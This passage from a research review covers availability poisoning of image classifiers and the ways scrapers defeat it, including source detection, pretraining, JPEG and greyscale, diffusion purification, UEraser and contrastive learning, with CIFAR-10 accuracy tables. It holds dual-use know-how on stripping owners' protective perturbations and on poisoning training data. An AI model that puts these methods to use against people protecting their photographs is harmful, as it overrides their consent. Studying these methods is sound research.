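If $\theta_t$ are the second network's parameters after $t$ steps and $\theta_t^{bad}$ are the first network's, the adjustment lowers

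$$\frac{\|\theta^{bad}_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^{bad}_{t+1}-\theta^{bad}_{t}\|^2}$$

The denominator is the squared length of the bad network's last step. It keeps the measure useful late in training, when all the steps are small.

The table compares the attack with two older ones on CIFAR-10. All three have a budget of 25/255, and the network scores 94.1% when trained only on clean images.

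| Share of images poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 91.9% | 90.1% | 90.9% | 19.2% |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 91.9% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 8.2% |
| Parameter matching | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 19.4% |

Parameter matching does far more damage when poisoned images are mixed with clean ones, but only if it can make large changes to the images. It changes colour values by up to a tenth of their range, three times the usual limit of 8/255. When changes were kept to 8/255 and 80% of the images were poisoned, the network still reached 90.9% accuracy.

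A scraper can also do better by throwing the poisoned images away. Fowl and colleagues' network, trained only on the clean fifth of CIFAR-10, reached 87.90% accuracy, almost 28 points more than when the other four fifths were included and poisoned by parameter matching. The training settings differed, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If the poisoned images all come from one source, the scraper can easily find them by training a separate network on each source and checking which one does badly on clean images. In the paper's tests, this identified the poisoned source every time.

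*Beyond Full Poisoning* replies that a scraper who discards the images still loses the use of them. That is fair, so detection defeats poison meant to ruin the model but not poison meant to keep the data from being used.

### Networks that start with pretraining

A scraper can also bring in clean data by starting from a network that someone else has already trained. This is common because it requires fewer labels and less computing time. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) took networks trained on ImageNet and continued training them on poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

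| Poison | ResNet-18 from random parameters | ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 13.54% | 54.20% |

The pretrained network reached only 84.10% on clean CIFAR-10, so robust error-minimising noise lowered its accuracy by less than ten percentage points. The gap between the columns is approximate, because two figures in the first column may come from different training settings. They match those in the original papers by Huang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues to the last digit.

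The shortcut account explains the recovery well. A network with random parameters learns the noise more easily than the picture. A pretrained network already has features for shapes and textures, so it can connect the picture with the label just as easily. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones.

The earlier training also has to be relevant. With error-minimising noise, a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs, reached 48.58% accuracy, while one pretrained on house numbers reached only 28.33%.

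Pretraining also makes poisoned images more useful when they are mixed with clean ones. A pretrained network scored 67.57% when trained on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, and adding the other nine tenths, poisoned with error-minimising noise, raised this to 77.28%. The gain was only three points in Fowl and colleagues' experiment, which used adversarial poison and no pretraining.

Making the noise against a pretrained network still left accuracy at 59.84%, so Li and colleagues designed noise that overrides the picture. They train a pretrained network on perturbed images with correct labels, then add each class's noise to images of other classes and adjust the noise until the network predicts that class. For example, the network has to classify a picture of a ship with the dog noise as a dog. The published dog images then carry a dog signal stronger than anything visible in them. With a noise budget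 of 8/255, this cut the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%.

Li and colleagues did not test adversarial poison, which could well give a different result. A pretrained network has not been trained on the artificial patterns of synthetic noise, but it may already respond to the faint natural patterns that adversarial poison adds. Pretraining might then help less, because the network would already have features for the poison as well as for the picture. Fine-tuning a pretrained network on class-targeted poison would test this.

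### Compression, greyscale and purification

Researchers tried JPEG compression against adversarial examples long before they tried it against poison. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often restored the correct prediction after a small one-step attack but failed when the perturbation was larger.

JPEG stores each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, with coarser rounding for finer patterns. Suppose a fine pattern has strength 43, the poison adds 6, and JPEG rounds to multiples of 20. Both 43 and 49 become 40, so the poison disappears. But if the original strength is 47, it becomes 40 without the poison and 60 with it, so compression enlarges the change from 6 to 20. The effect of compression therefore depends on the picture, and a regular perturbation turns into irregular errors.

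*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) reports this effect in poisons that target image generators. Compression at quality 25 turned the changes to the colour values from two clusters into a single bell-shaped distribution, like that of random noise. If the same happens to adversarial poison, compression should restore much of a classifier's accuracy, since random noise with a budget of 8/255 lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about four points.

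Li and colleagues measured how much compression helps a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| JPEG quality | Clean images | Error-minimising noise | Synthetic separable noise | Li and colleagues' poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 84.10% | 61.82% | 54.20% | 14.40% |
| 90 | 82.64% | 68.22% | 55.47% | 15.91% |
| 50 | 80.03% | 69.91% | 63.48% | 17.12% |
| 20 | 75.64% | 74.18% | 68.53% | 27.48% |
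| 10 | 73.95% | 74.46% | 71.00% | 68.08% |

JPEG compression at quality 10 removes the effect of error-minimising noise, but it also lowers accuracy with clean images by ten points. The synthetic noise withstands more compression, probably because it consists of patches 8 pixels wide. JPEG preserves such coarse patterns better than fine ones.

Greyscale conversion removes a different part of the perturbation. A common formula weights red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114. If a poison raises a pixel's red value by 8 and lowers its green value by 4, the grey value changes by less than 0.05. The conversion therefore removes cues that depend on small colour differences while preserving the shape of a dog.

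*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) combines greyscale conversion, JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of colour levels. According to *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026), Liu and colleagues found greyscale broadly effective against protective noise. Dang and colleagues also point out that owners who know about these few operations can design their noise to survive them.

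A diffusion model can attempt a more thorough repair by adding enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then removing the noise using what it has learned about natural images. This may also restore faint patterns that normally accompany dogs, so that the patterns match the label "dog" again. Zhang and colleagues report that diffusion purification weakens the perturbations people use to hide their faces from recognition systems. They list 48 methods for protecting images against training and describe only three as resistant to purification, none of which is adversarial poisoning.

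Some of this processing isn't meant to remove the protection. Zhang and colleagues note that social media platforms often recompress uploaded pictures. A platform can add the perturbation itself after compression, but a user who perturbs a photograph before uploading it can't stop the platform from changing it.

### Stronger augmentation

The ordinary augmentations that Fowl and colleagues tried did little against adversarial poison. UEraser, a stronger form of augmentation that appeared in 2023, makes several altered copies of each training image, for instance by swapping the colour channels, and trains on the copy with the highest loss.

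UEraser differs from ordinary augmentation in that it picks the altered copy of an image with the highest loss. If a network relies on the poison, its loss is low while the poison is intact and rises when an alteration breaks it, so the chosen copy tends to be one in which the shortcut no longer works. Adversarial training also looks for high-loss versions of an image, but it allows only small changes, while UEraser makes large, visible ones that leave the object recognisable.

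Dang and colleagues tested UEraser on six poisons with a budget of 8/255. They used the version in APBench, a benchmark that offers common implementations of availability attacks and defences. The networks trained for 200 epochs and chose the highest-loss copy only during the first 50. A ResNet-18 then reached the following accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 images:

| Training data | Accuracy with UEraser |
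|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.93% |
| Adversarial poison | 88.39% |
| Error-minimising noise | 83.88% |
| Autoregressive noise | 89.36% |
| NTGA | 90.21% |
| DeepConfuse | 89.66% |

For adversarial poison, this accuracy is about five points higher than the 83.01% that Fowl and colleagues obtained with adversarial training, though the settings differ. Under the same augmentation, the poison lowers accuracy by only 3.5 points compared with clean images. ResNet-50, a different architecture, reached slightly higher accuracy (89.10%).

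The method needs some tuning. On error-minimising noise, changing only the order of the alterations raised accuracy from 69.24% to 83.88%. The method also takes more computing because, according to Dang and colleagues, it lengthens training from 30 to 200 epochs.

Their own method replaces the random choice of alterations with one learned by gradient ascent. They learned it on error-minimising noise, where it gave 80.0%, compared with only 22.10% on autoregressive noise. They suggest that it transfers only between shortcuts of similar structure, and cite its 80.0% on adversarial poison as support. That figure needs checking, because the ResNet-18 results on adversarial poison are identical to those on error-minimising noise for both their method and the random control, which looks like a copying error.

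### Training without class labels

An image owner doesn't know what a scraper will use the images to train, and many networks now learn without class labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match two altered copies of one image, so a cue for the label "cat" has no direct use. A perturbation can still provide a shortcut, because if both copies contain the same faint pattern, the network can match them by the pattern instead of the object.

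However, contrastive learning alters images strongly, including through heavy cropping and colour changes, so a perturbation made for ordinary classification may not survive. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) therefore uses contrastive-style augmentation while making supervised poisons. One version, augmented adversarial poisoning, adapts the loss-raising attack. The augmentation favours patterns that remain in both altered copies of an image, so one perturbation can disturb learning both with and without labels. Zhang and colleagues classify it as resistant to such changes in the scraper's training method, but list no evidence of its use in practice.

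Results on other tasks are mixed, so noise made to hide one kind of information can't be relied on to hide another. Ye and colleagues found that poisoned images remain useful for tasks such as segmentation, but this finding came from error-minimising, one-pixel and autoregressive poisons, not adversarial ones. Li and colleagues saw more damage when they tested synthetic separable noise on a different segmentation dataset. The score for aeroplanes, which measures overlap with the correct region, fell from 80.9% to 41.3%. The scores for birds, boats and bottles also fell, but the score for bicycles rose from 35.6% to 50.2%.

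### Images that owners can't change later

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). An owner perturbs a photograph once, and the perturbation has to defeat every training method that anyone develops afterwards. A scraper who fails today can keep the copy and try again in five years. Zhang and colleagues agree that owners can't optimise a perturbation again after releasing the image. They add that success against a scraper who doesn't know about the protection is little evidence that it will work against one who does.

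Later results support the objection. UEraser appeared two years after adversarial poisoning and works on images that scrapers had already collected. Li and colleagues found that pretrained vision transformers resisted protective noise better than older networks did, and still reached over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one kind of noise.

One reply is to make stronger perturbations, as Li and colleagues did for pretrained networks and Fu and colleagues did for adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues argue that protection will remain possible as long as models learn by following gradients, because such models keep relying on patterns that people don't see. Both replies help with photographs that owners have yet to publish, but not with those that scrapers already have.

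A better reply is that protection can be worth having even if it eventually fails. Having to test every source, repeat training runs or wait for a new method slows scrapers down, and some will decide that the images aren't worth the effort. How much this delay helps depends on the image. A company's product photographs may lose their value within a year, but a person's face stays recognisable for decades, so the objection is strongest for face recognition, the use that Fowl and colleagues and Huang and colleagues had most in mind.

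None of these experiments shows an effect on a model trained on web-scale data. The largest dataset Fowl and colleagues used was ImageNet, and they controlled all the training images. Of the 48 methods Zhang and colleagues list, three have evidence from systems or users outside the researchers' control, and none has evidence from sustained use. Two of those three target image generators rather than classifiers.

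The results on mixed data suggest that, at that scale, poison could at most keep the protected photographs from contributing to what the model learns. They would be a small part of a huge collection, and most would show things that also appear in clean photographs. The model would still learn what dogs look like, for example, from the clean photographs of dogs. Poison is more promising for protecting a private person's face, because there may be no clean photographs of it to learn from, but the only test of this covered here involved 50 people in a research dataset.
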